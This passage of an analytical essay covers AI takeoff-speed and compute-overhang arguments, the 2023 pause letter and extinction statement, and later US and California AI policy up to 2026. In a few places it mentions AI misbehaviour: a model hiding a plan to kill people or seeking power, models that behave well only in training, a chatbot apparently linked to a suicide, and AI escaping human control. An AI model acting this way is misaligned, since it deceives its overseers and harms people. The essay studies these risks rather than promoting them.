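Sam Altman defended a similar trade in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also from February 2023. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI arrives soon and then improves gradually. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post from mid-2023, set out the strongest case for this view that its two authors could find. They didn't work at OpenAI, and neither fully accepted the conclusion.

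A gradual takeoff gives governments time to respond. It also lets researchers use each generation of AI to help align the next, say GPT-5 to align GPT-6, which works better if the two are close in capability. According to the post, a long wait followed by a gradual takeoff would be better still, but a long wait makes a gradual takeoff less likely, partly because unused computing power may build up and partly because it gets harder for developers to agree.

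In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier. All of them were Western, most acknowledged the risk, and training took so much computing power that outsiders could see who was doing it. The post predicted that more competitors would appear with time, including Chinese ones, and they did. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157 on Epoch AI's index. The best model scored 162, a lead of about four months at the recent rate of progress. However, rapid progress may have attracted some of those competitors, so their arrival isn't clear evidence that hurrying was the better choice.

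One commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies can choose only whether to accelerate, without knowing what kind of world they are in. The commenter imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and the chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. In the other, overhang matters a lot and alignment is merely tricky, and the chance is 50% if they accelerate and 5% if they don't. Averaged over both worlds, the chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it.

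The comparison favors acceleration because it assumes that holding back achieves almost nothing in the hard world. If a long delay there gave researchers time to solve alignment, and so raised the chance of survival above 45%, holding back would be the better policy.

### How overhang ties speed to calm

The value-of-time argument is about the speed of AI development and doesn't involve public alarm. The overhang argument links speed to alarm. If frightened voters demanded a moratorium and governments banned large training runs, chips and know-how would pile up during the ban, and capabilities would jump when it ended or somebody evaded it. Alarm would then have made a gradual takeoff sudden, so a person who accepts every step has a reason to prevent the alarm as well as the ban.

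Several steps in this argument are open to doubt. Chip production depends on a long and fragile supply chain, so a few governments could slow it along with the training runs. An early AGI also may not leave less room for a jump. If AGI came within a few years of 2023, companies would still have been far from spending all they could on computing, and they could have scaled up enormously during the takeoff. Altman's claim makes more sense as a comparison with a long halt in research, after which chips might be so cheap that a small group could run dangerous AI on a modest cluster.

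Conjecture quoted Christiano on another kind of overhang, in people's beliefs. He had written that without RLHF people would underestimate AI for longer, and that change would come more abruptly once they realized their mistake. This version of the argument counts against keeping the public calm, because if somebody advances AI quickly while playing it down, the public underestimates it more each year.

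Conjecture replied that nobody can draw a clear line between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Its example was *chain-of-thought prompting*, which means asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. Conjecture said a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it spread, and that this delay held AI back considerably. Christiano disagreed. He thought the trick became popular when models became good enough to use it, and that the delay had almost no effect on the pace of AI progress.

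The two also disagreed about whether AI had to develop as it did. Christiano took the path of development as given and considered how fast the field would move along it. Conjecture thought that large, general language models were an accident of history and one of the worse paths for safety. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had drawn the field's attention to scaling. Without them, researchers might have broken problems into parts and solved them with smaller networks, or built systems out of explicit symbols. If so, an early push toward scaling can do harm that slowing down later cannot undo. But it is hard to say how long researchers would have overlooked a method that worked so well.

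According to a commenter under the post, closing an overhang early clearly helps if somebody would almost certainly close it eventually and closing it early brings no extra investment or ideas. Both conditions would hold if a button made half of all the remaining research happen at once, then halted research for as long as that half would have taken, with nothing else changed. Real product launches rarely meet both conditions, since impressive products attract money.

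Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in 2025, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubted that keeping every chip busy would make progress gradual. The step from chimpanzee to human intelligence was small and continuous in one sense, but other animals had no time to adapt to the result. Similarly, an AI that needs much of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs that soon allow thousands of copies to run. There seems to be plenty of room for such improvements, since a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb.

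Yudkowsky and Soares also pointed out that training a model can take far more chips than running it. If training takes 100,000 chips and each copy runs on ten, a company could start 10,000 copies on the day training ends, even if no chips had been idle before then. Using hardware as soon as it becomes available therefore does not remove this kind of overhang.

Their main objection concerns the value of later time. They don't think building more AIs sooner teaches people how to make AIs care about the right things. Soares has argued that alignment needs *serial* effort, meaning steps that must be done one after another. If each step takes a year, adding many researchers near the end can't make up for a year lost at the beginning, so *w* is close to 1. Christiano knew this argument in 2023 and rejected it, saying Soares had offered no real evidence for it.

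Yudkowsky and Soares called the overhang argument an excuse, because Altman cited it in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This is a reason to doubt that the argument guided OpenAI's decisions, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### Does progress now slow progress later?

Conjecture's post included a graph showing that a small push at the bottom of an exponential curve would make catastrophe arrive much earlier. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that compounding adds nothing to the harm. Suppose capability doubles every year and AI becomes dangerous at 1,024 times its present level, ten doublings away. A discovery that doubles capability overnight is equivalent to one year of the whole field's progress, so the danger arrives one year sooner, after nine years instead of ten.

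Shah used this curve to argue that early pushes do less harm than Conjecture feared, but it also counts against the value-of-time argument. None of the lost year is regained later, so *g* is 0 and the net gain is −1 however valuable later time is. Time is regained only if early progress makes later progress slower than it would have been.

In a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a researcher at AI Impacts, Grace's organization, described three simple models of technological progress. Each implies a different value of *g* for a leap worth one year.

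| What drives progress | What a leap of one year does | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| A trend that depends only on the date | Progress falls back to the trend, and danger comes when it would have come anyway | 1 |
| Discoveries that arrive at random and add up | Danger comes a full year sooner | 0 |
| A limited stock of discoveries that gradually runs out | Danger comes somewhat sooner | Between 0 and 1 |

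AI Impacts had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies. A large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress in percentage terms, which fits a *g* of 0. The researcher said the work was preliminary and unpublished, with a small data set and no rigorous statistics. Most of the technologies had also not yet begun to level off, the researcher cautioned. The researcher still guessed that Christiano was right, and thought the limited-stock picture was closest to the truth.

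### Why keeping people calm lowers the value of later time

Christiano gave two reasons why later time is worth more, and public calm weakens only the second. The first is that researchers will have better systems to study, which will help them whatever the public thinks. The second is that safety investment and other adaptation will have grown. That growth happens because people see the danger coming and want to do something about it, which for the general public means being alarmed.

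Suppose, using invented numbers, that an hour of safety work near the danger is worth twice as much as an hour now, and that worried voters, donors and officials triple the number of hours worked. A year near the danger is then worth six present years. Giving up one year now to regain Christiano's half year later produces a net gain of 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2 present years. If a campaign of reassurance keeps the number of hours at today's level, a year near the danger is worth only two present years and the net gain is zero.

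Someone who favors reducing public alarm can answer that the right people will worry anyway. AI companies and specialist funders can pay for technical research without public pressure. This answer is less convincing for laws and for how ordinary people adapt, both of which *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* lists among the benefits of having more time later. The paper notes that regulation is often a response to events. It also expects the leading companies to slow down once a test reveals dangerous capabilities. A company could justify slowing down to investors more easily if its customers and government were worried too.

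The strategist's other answer is that alarm might lower the value of later time. Frightened lawmakers could pass rules that obstruct safety research, or companies could become secretive. In the example above, if alarm tripled the hours but bad rules cut the value of each hour to a third, reassuring the public would lose nothing. Whether alarm would have this effect depends on what alarmed publics do, which can't be worked out from the formula.

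The strategy also has to persuade others. A commenter on the forum post had spent months explaining the case for speed to people in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, and they tended to assume it was motivated reasoning. The commenter expected governments to be even more skeptical, since most people are conservative about new technology.

Some people in the same debate drew the opposite lesson and proposed accelerating AI so that it would frighten people. They pointed to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download from 2022. It did limited harm but quickly made artists and others take AI seriously, and they thought it had done more to persuade people than any theoretical argument. In its most extreme form, the proposal would allow every kind of misuse and small accident until just before AI escapes human control, and then stop everything. That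 requires knowing where that point is and being able to stop everyone at once. Like Drexler's argument for an early start, it also depends on the public reacting in time.

### The record to late 2026

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its early scores show something like the lull that Christiano would have predicted. GPT-4 scored 126.2 when OpenAI released it in March 2023. The next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and scored 126.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described GPT-4's time at the top as a record. But OpenAI had been ahead of its rivals, so the lull may reflect the time they needed to catch up rather than a shortage of easy gains. The scores are also uncertain by about five points in either direction.

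Progress then sped up. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI dated the change to around April 2024 and estimated that the index then began to grow 90% faster. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete shows a smaller acceleration of 40% later that year.

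Reasoning models also bear on the dispute about chain-of-thought prompting. In 2023 Christiano asked what great improvement anyone had gained by training models to reason step by step, and noted that ChatGPT didn't do it. Within two years, such training accompanied the fastest progress on record. Conjecture was right that the idea mattered, but Christiano may still have been right that secrecy would not have delayed it for long.

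The acceleration alone doesn't measure *g*, which compares the actual world with one where GPT-4 came later. Progress might have sped up even more in that world, with more chips available. But the acceleration does make it unlikely that the leap of 2022 and 2023 used up the easy gains and left a long, slow approach to dangerous AI.

Automated research challenges the argument more directly. Christiano expected lost time to be regained later because progress was limited by things that grow at their own pace, such as the number of trained researchers. If AI does the research, those things no longer limit progress. In the extreme case, where the pace depends only on how good AI already is, every stage starts earlier but takes as long as it would have anyway. Then *g* is 0, however steep the curve is. It becomes negative if early success also attracts money and chips that shorten the later stages,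 and in that case the loss grows as later time becomes more valuable. If speeding up by a year now also removes half a year later, and each later year is worth ten present years, the net result is −0.5 × 10 − 1 = −6, a loss of six present years.

The evidence for such a change is recent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running models.

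METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further and tried to measure the effect on progress. After eleven weeks at the company, METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, and Christiano's argument depends on them.

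The figures are uncertain, however. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. At an 80% success rate, benchmark trends imply that AI can handle tasks 33 times longer than those OpenAI's agents managed inside the company.

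In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI said that computing power limits research, and that this limit may matter more as others disappear. AI can write code faster, but a chip factory still takes years to build. So while computing power is scarce, some of the time given up now may still come back later (*g* may be above zero), even if human researchers no longer hold progress back.

OpenAI's September report also offers a small test of the overhang argument. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra in the training work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59%, and about 85% of that lost computing power went to other models. Few chips sat idle, so a partial limit would probably leave less unused hardware than proponents of the overhang argument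 assume. But it would also slow AI less, because researchers would keep learning from the models they were still allowed to train. This evidence covers only one week at one company, so it is a weak guide to the effects of a national ban lasting years.

By then some of OpenAI's own leaders wanted to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules. This is compatible with what OpenAI argued in 2023. If dangerous AI is near, the year lost by speeding up is one of the valuable later years. Suppose a year of safety work in 2026 is worth ten years of work in 2023, and a year just before the danger is worth twelve. The later year is then worth only 1.2 years of work in 2026. If speeding up by a year in 2026 regains half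 a year later, it gains the equivalent of 0.6 years of 2026 work and loses one, for a net loss of 0.4 years.

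## 2023 and 2024: the first wave of public alarm and the case for cooling it

In February 2023, while Christiano and Conjecture were arguing about exchange rates, ChatGPT was less than three months old and much of the public was trying out a language model for the first time. On March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. More than 30,000 people signed it.

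The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated May 30, announced the next warning, a single sentence in which scientists and executives ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, but Meta's leaders did not. The release also cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, so many Americans were already worried before the statement came out.

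Some people signed the first letter without fully agreeing with it. For *Why They're Worried*, written for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked 143 early signatories why they had signed, and 37 answered. Almost none of the 37 had expected a pause. Most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents thought AI was moving too fast and wanted regulators and the public to notice. Some also hoped to give developers an excuse to be careful.

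Bostrom would have called this second-guessing, and it has the drawback he described, because readers took the experts' signatures to mean they agreed with the text. The sample is small, though, and signatories with reservations may have been the most eager to explain themselves.

### Warning too early

By June 2023, some people who shared the fear of extinction were worrying that the warnings had succeeded too soon. In the scenario they feared, AI capable of killing everyone is 15 to 40 years away, but the public hears "extinction" and assumes it is near, because news coverage tends to drop the uncertainty. Politicians stake their reputations on the subject. By 2028, AI has brought useful products and some ordinary harms but no extinction, and the alarm of 2023 looks silly. The leaders whose cooperation matters most remember being embarrassed, just as the real danger is beginning.

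People making this argument advised saying plainly that the date was unknown and quite possibly more than a decade off, and explaining why preparation had to start anyway. None of them asked for silence. They also advised staying on good terms with researchers who studied AI's present harms, since those researchers might later seem to have been right. Unlike the low-alarm strategy, which lowers alarm by being less candid, this advice would lower it by being more candid about timing.

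One reply was that AI would keep getting more impressive, so even if catastrophe were 20 or 30 years off, people in 2033 would see where the technology was heading and wouldn't feel that anyone had cried wolf. The person who had raised the worry thought this plausible, even likely.

A skeptic answered that impressive AI would reassure people, who would use it every day without harm and conclude that the doomsayers had nearly deprived them of something wonderful. Training methods such as RLHF would keep chatbots' output acceptable, so most people would never see the kind of failure they had been warned about. If the public did turn against AI, it would be over jobs and misinformation, and that backlash might restrict what companies could sell without affecting research on more dangerous models. Others doubted that AI would seem harmless for long, citing a chatbot that had apparently contributed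 to a suicide.

The false-alarm effect should count for more when dangerous AI is likely to be a long way off. In a hypothetical example, there is a 30% chance that dangerous AI arrives within ten years. Early warnings reduce the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points if it does, but raise it by 1 point if it arrives later, because of lost credibility. On average, warning early lowers the risk by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points. If the chance of an early arrival is only 10%, warning early instead raises the risk by an average of 0.5 points.

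This argument requires a long harmless period, and that has not happened. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning the public more urgently in September 2026 than in 2023. A milder version of the problem had appeared by December 2024, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount the predictions because companies kept releasing models and the world had not ended.

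This was a little unfair to the people who gave the warnings. Neither the letter nor the statement gave a date for catastrophe, and Hinton's forecast of smarter-than-human AI within 5 to 20 years can't be proved wrong before 2043. But to an ordinary listener, a demand to stop at GPT-4 sounds like a prediction that the next model will be dangerous, and stronger models came out in 2024 without a disaster. A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Programmers spent years fixing the date bug that threatened computers on January 1, 2000, and when the day passed quietly, many people decided there had never been a problem.

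### Bostrom's fear of overshoot

In November 2023, Bostrom told UnHerd, a British online magazine, that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI, and that rising concern might lead to that outcome. He thought such a "permafrost" was unlikely, but more likely than it had been a year earlier. He still wanted concern to rise slightly and then level off.

He doubted that anyone could arrange this, because people follow one another. AI might become so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it, and governments might then use existing AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship to make that orthodoxy permanent. Meanwhile, humanity could die out in some other way, perhaps through synthetic biology.

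Bostrom had a reason to want AI fairly early, because he expected that AI, if it went well, would deal with the risks from other technologies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 10% chance of killing everyone and that superintelligent AI carries a 20% chance. If AI comes last, humanity has to survive all three, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 35%. If AI comes first, the total is only the 20% risk from AI itself. Bostrom added that people need time to prepare for AI. If hurrying doubles the risk from AI to 40%, letting AI come last is safer, at 35%.

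People soon took Bostrom's interview remarks in a direction he hadn't chosen. A Twitter user announced that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk and now feared that a herd mentality would crush AI. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* used the interview as evidence that the people raising the alarm were going too far. Bostrom had said yes when the interviewer asked whether he regretted the focus on risk, but he had also said that AI was more dangerous than most people realized.

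In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) agreed that concern had become more likely to overshoot but thought it was still far too low. He expected more capable AI to frighten people whatever anyone said, and he worried that they would fear the wrong things and demand precautions that did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. He thought the only remedy was to warn loudly about the right dangers. In his view, a society needs less fear when its precautions are better aimed, so anyone who wants less alarm should help design better rules.

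He also quoted Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Bensinger thought underreaction was much more likely than overreaction and would be much worse. But he took overreaction seriously, and said MIRI's leaders would regard never building AGI as "the worst catastrophe in history". He expected some excess caution even in futures that turned out well, because real societies rarely get such things exactly right. The AI safety researcher Rob Miles doubted that "too much" and "too little" were the right terms. He expected society to take dramatic steps that achieved little and neglect simple ones that would help.

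People disagree partly because they differ on how large the danger is. Suppose a harsh set of rules would halve the risk from AI but add 10 percentage points of risk from permanent tyranny. Someone who puts the AI risk at 80% would expect the rules to lower the total risk to 50%, while someone who puts it at 10% would expect them to raise the total to 15%. The first person therefore has reason to want an alarmed public and the second has reason to fear one, even though both believe AI could end humanity.

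### Whether a society can recover from overshoot

A commenter under Mowshowitz's post argued for erring on the side of caution, because humanity would have a thousand years to correct too much caution but could not correct a failure at alignment, which would kill everyone. Mowshowitz doubted that fear could lock a society into a choice forever. He thought it would be extremely hard to indefinitely keep everyone from building AGI, and put the chance of success between 1% and 10%, provided AGI isn't too difficult technically and civilization survives the next few decades.

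History partly supports the commenter. After decades of campaigning, the United States banned alcohol in 1920, then lifted the ban in 1933. Biologists began a moratorium on gene splicing in 1974 and ended it the next year. The delay in testing strep A vaccines, which Grace had described, lasted about 30 years. Bans on human cloning, which the Future of Life Institute cited as a precedent, have lasted, but few people have a strong reason to want them lifted. Ending a ban on AI, like ending the ban on alcohol, would make some people very rich.

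But none of those bans came with technology that could stop the public from changing its mind, so they don't answer Bostrom's fear of a locked-in orthodoxy. Delay also has risks. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI destroys civilization for good, the chance is about 5% over 50 years but 63% over a thousand. An overshoot of a few decades is therefore probably recoverable, but one that lasts for centuries may not be. Another commenter objected that these dangers have remedies other than superintelligence. Settlements away from Earth, for example, would protect humanity from a pandemic.

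Correcting the mistake also wouldn't bring back the people who died during the delay, and roughly 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. Bostrom later gave these deaths much more weight. The commenter was right that, of the two errors, only extinction is certain to be permanent. But calling overshoot correctable assumes that it ends fairly soon, which people who fear overshoot doubt.

### The pause that governments would actually adopt

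In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued that even a short pause could do harm. Researchers make complicated systems safe through trial and error, and a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align quite well. Her evidence was the period before GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. She thought their theories from those years had mostly failed and some had misled the field.

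The comparison has two weaknesses. RLHF, which Belrose counted among the field's great successes, dates from that period, when Christiano and others tested it in 2017 on video games and simulated robots. Researchers could also still have studied GPT-4 during a pause in 2023, and nobody understood its inner workings well.

Belrose was optimistic about alignment in general. Developers can read and change every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a child's brain, and training adjusts all the connections at once. She argued that training would almost surely weaken a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan wouldn't improve the model's score. Commenters replied that seeking power might help with many tasks, and that nobody could yet distinguish a model that would behave well anywhere from one that had learned to behave well in training. Readers who accept Belrose's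 view of training have less reason to be alarmed, regardless of what effects alarm has.

Her political argument doesn't depend on that optimism. She asked readers to compare their ideal pause with the one governments would adopt. The ideal pause is worldwide and covers hardware, and governments lift it gradually. She expected a real one to cover only some Western countries and leave out chip research, which would create an overhang. She also predicted that the least careful researchers would work for labs elsewhere, remotely if necessary, and that other governments would use the time to catch up. Safety researchers would need official approval for their experiments, which would slow their work, and companies would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. When to end the pause would become a culture war issue. If countries did agree on a worldwide ban, she feared that the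 power needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

This matters to the dispute about alarm because frightened voters can push for a law but don't control what it says. Some people open to a pause had a similar concern. *We're Not Ready*, a forum post from the same year, tentatively favored a strong moratorium, partly for the signal it would send to other countries. But the post argued that a pause would be bad if it relied on executive orders that the next party in power was likely to cancel, was enforced unevenly, and had no effect on hardware or algorithms.

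Most of Belrose's predictions remain untested because the alarm of 2023 didn't lead to a pause. Her argument counts against alarm only to the extent that alarm leads to a pause, and it has little bearing on milder results such as testing and reporting rules.

### Publicity and party politics

Another argument for keeping the public calm is that the US Congress may find it easier to act on issues that get little attention. *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress* (Yglesias and Bazelon, 2021) pointed out that Congress passes a surprising amount of bipartisan law on subjects few voters follow. Under Trump, for example, it put $35 billion into clean-energy research through a bill that was not widely seen as a climate bill. On high-profile issues such as gun control, it usually deadlocks.

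Their explanation is that public attention makes votes more partisan. If voters are watching, passing a bill counts as a victory for the president, and members of the other party who helped pass it risk losing a primary election. Members can judge the bill on its merits when nobody is watching. This implies that an advocate without enough votes to overcome the opposition should brief congressional staff and avoid publicity.

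A commenter on Mowshowitz's post applied this to AI and concluded that almost all public advocacy was harmful. The commenter predicted that once extinction became a famous issue, the left would want to regulate AI bias and the right would want to build AI faster than China. Others were less sure, because the parties might compete to avoid looking soft on AI. The first signs also pointed to a different split, since a Fox News reporter asked the White House about an article by Yudkowsky and a Republican senator, John Kennedy, raised extinction at a hearing.

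The theory may also have cause and effect backwards. Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* suggested that some bills pass because they are uncontroversial, and that obscurity contributes little. The 2021 infrastructure law won votes from both parties in the Senate despite heavy coverage. On this view, keeping quiet about AI would help only if the parties had no deeper reason to disagree about it.

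Congress tried something like quiet dealmaking. In the fall of 2023 a bipartisan group of senators began a series of closed-door forums on AI, and in May 2024 the group published a roadmap. Congress passed no law on the safety of frontier models in either year. But the public knew about the forums, and cameras filmed Musk and Altman arriving, so their failure is weak evidence about what lawmakers could achieve with little public attention.

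Campaigners can also make their case in public without asking for a pause. *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (Clare, 2023) begins with people who block new housing. They usually say they want homes to be affordable and to leave room for birds, which is hard to argue with, and rarely say they are against houses. Someone who wants AI to stop could likewise ask only for strict safety standards. This might well work better than demanding a halt, but a person who privately wants a halt and never says so is understating their position, which damages trust as much as any other second-guessing.

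### The case for rousing the public

For years, people working on AI safety had operated mostly behind the scenes, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes as an "inside game". Campaigners for a pause thought this was not enough and wanted to add pressure from outside, modelled on animal welfare campaigns. Meat companies negotiate with moderate groups partly because more radical ones break into farms at night to film the animals. Similarly, AI companies might welcome outside evaluators if the alternative were an angry public.

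Critics of staying quiet argued that silence wouldn't keep AI out of politics, because the public would still hear about it from companies and politicians with their own interests. They also argued that people find it hard to believe a technology is deadly when those who say so are helping to build it. They warned against waiting because once people depend on advanced AI, they will be less willing to stop it, even if the danger becomes clearer.

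The campaigners wanted to make companies prove that AI was safe, rather than leave everyone else to prove that it was dangerous. They thought "pause" was a good slogan because it is short and hard to misrepresent. In one poll taken the week after the open letter, about 60% of American adults supported a pause, and in another 51% did. Like Grace, the campaigners thought that even clumsy rules could help. Federal environmental reviews take 3.4 years on average. A delay that long would be very valuable if dangerous AI were five years away, provided it didn't also hold up safety research.

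The campaigners also appealed to history. Public campaigns helped women win the vote in the United States, and scientists who warned about nuclear weapons helped create the movement that pushed governments toward arms treaties. Failed movements are easier to forget, so these examples show that public pressure can work but not how often it does. The campaigners' examples also included Prohibition, which was a major success for advocates but, in most people's view, a bad law.

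They conceded that AI safety could become partisan. Their worst case was that Trump would adopt the slogan "Pause AI" and his opponents would turn against the idea overnight. But they thought AI would become political anyway, and that a broad coalition was the best protection. Critics of public campaigns worried instead that pressure would lead AI companies to work on looking safe instead of being safe. This is most likely to happen where the public can't check a company's claims, which is one reason outside testing matters to both sides.

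### What the wave produced

The warnings reached governments. In September 2023 the European Commission tweeted the central words of the extinction statement as its own view. But Bostrom told UnHerd that technical progress was the main reason public debate had changed, because people had seen how much each GPT model improved on the last. The warnings and the models arrived together, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. It is easier to ask what the warnings added to each policy.

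Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI safety summit on June 7, 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, countries including the United States and China endorsed a declaration. According to the UK Government, they agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Bengio, who had signed both the letter and the statement, took charge of an international scientific report on AI safety.

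ChatGPT alone might have led to a summit on AI, but probably not to one so focused on catastrophe. Much of the credit for that focus belongs to the warnings, and more to alarmed experts than to an alarmed public, since few voters were demanding a summit. Someone who favors keeping public alarm low could reasonably argue that private briefings would have achieved the same thing, but the experts had been briefing officials for years with much less effect.

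Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at the time of the summit, to test advanced models. Both institutes outlasted the governments that created them, though under new names; the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They may be the most durable result of the wave and, as Yglesias and Bazelon might have predicted, they are technical bodies that most people have never heard of.

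**The US executive order.** On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they trained models above a very high threshold of computing power, and to share their safety test results. Alarm about catastrophe probably explains these requirements better than it explains the rest of the order, which covered civil rights, privacy, jobs and immigration and drew on work begun before ChatGPT.

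Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This fits the warning in *We're Not Ready* about relying on executive orders, and partly fits the theory that presidential attention makes an issue partisan. But in their 2024 platform, Republicans had attacked the order for hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas, without mentioning fear of extinction. Trump might well have revoked a prominent Biden order on AI even if nobody had warned about catastrophe. The order was vulnerable because a president could undo it with one signature, and alarm had not been strong enough to get a law through Congress.

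Alarm had its most direct influence on California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organization behind the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and protect employees who reported dangers. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The bill was far milder than a pause, and both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins.

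OpenAI, Meta, Google, many investors and some prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed SB 1047. Musk supported it. The fight didn't follow party lines, which counts against the simplest version of the partisanship argument. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He said it could give the public a false sense of security by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

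Alarm was a large part of why the bill reached Newsom's desk, but its role in the veto is harder to judge. Talk of extinction made it easier for opponents to mock the bill as science fiction, but companies facing new legal duties would have fought it anyway. In the weeks before the veto, Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and the use of actors' digital likenesses.

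## 2025 to mid-2026: fast progress under light rules, and the objections

Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, Vice President JD Vance spoke at an AI summit in Paris, a successor to the one at Bletchley Park. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told the other leaders that he had come to talk about opportunity and that "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that heavy regulation could kill a young industry. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would mainly benefit that company. The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not.

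Vance conceded that his position didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He ended his speech by describing a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones (*Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, 2025). That comparison covers misuse by an enemy but not the possibility of AI escaping everyone's control.

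### How light rules became US policy

In July 2025 the administration turned the speech into a program, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In it, three of Trump's advisers wrote that the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They told agencies to find and repeal rules that slowed AI down and to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, but said states could still pass "prudent" ones.

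The plan also included a good deal of safety work. It acknowledged that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems "are poorly understood" and that nobody could reliably predict what such a system would do. It proposed a military research program on understanding and controlling AI, along with more government testing of models. The main reason was that the armed forces can't rely on a system whose behavior they can't predict, but someone who fears extinction from AI would want much of the same research.

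Congress was less willing to restrain the states. Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed a year earlier. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

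Trump then used an executive order to pursue part of what the Senate had refused. His December 11 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the most onerous laws, and states with listed laws could lose some of their federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the order relied on the threat of lawsuits and lost grants.

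Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety, data centers or the states' own use of AI. He did not exempt laws about catastrophic risk, though the advisers could add other exemptions. He also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might unconstitutionally force AI companies to disclose information. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, which is the mildest form of outside check.

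### Why the government wanted speed

The administration's stated reasons were economic growth and rivalry with China. Some officials also doubted that the danger was real. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and one of the plan's three signatories, wrote in August 2025 that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. In October he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favor.

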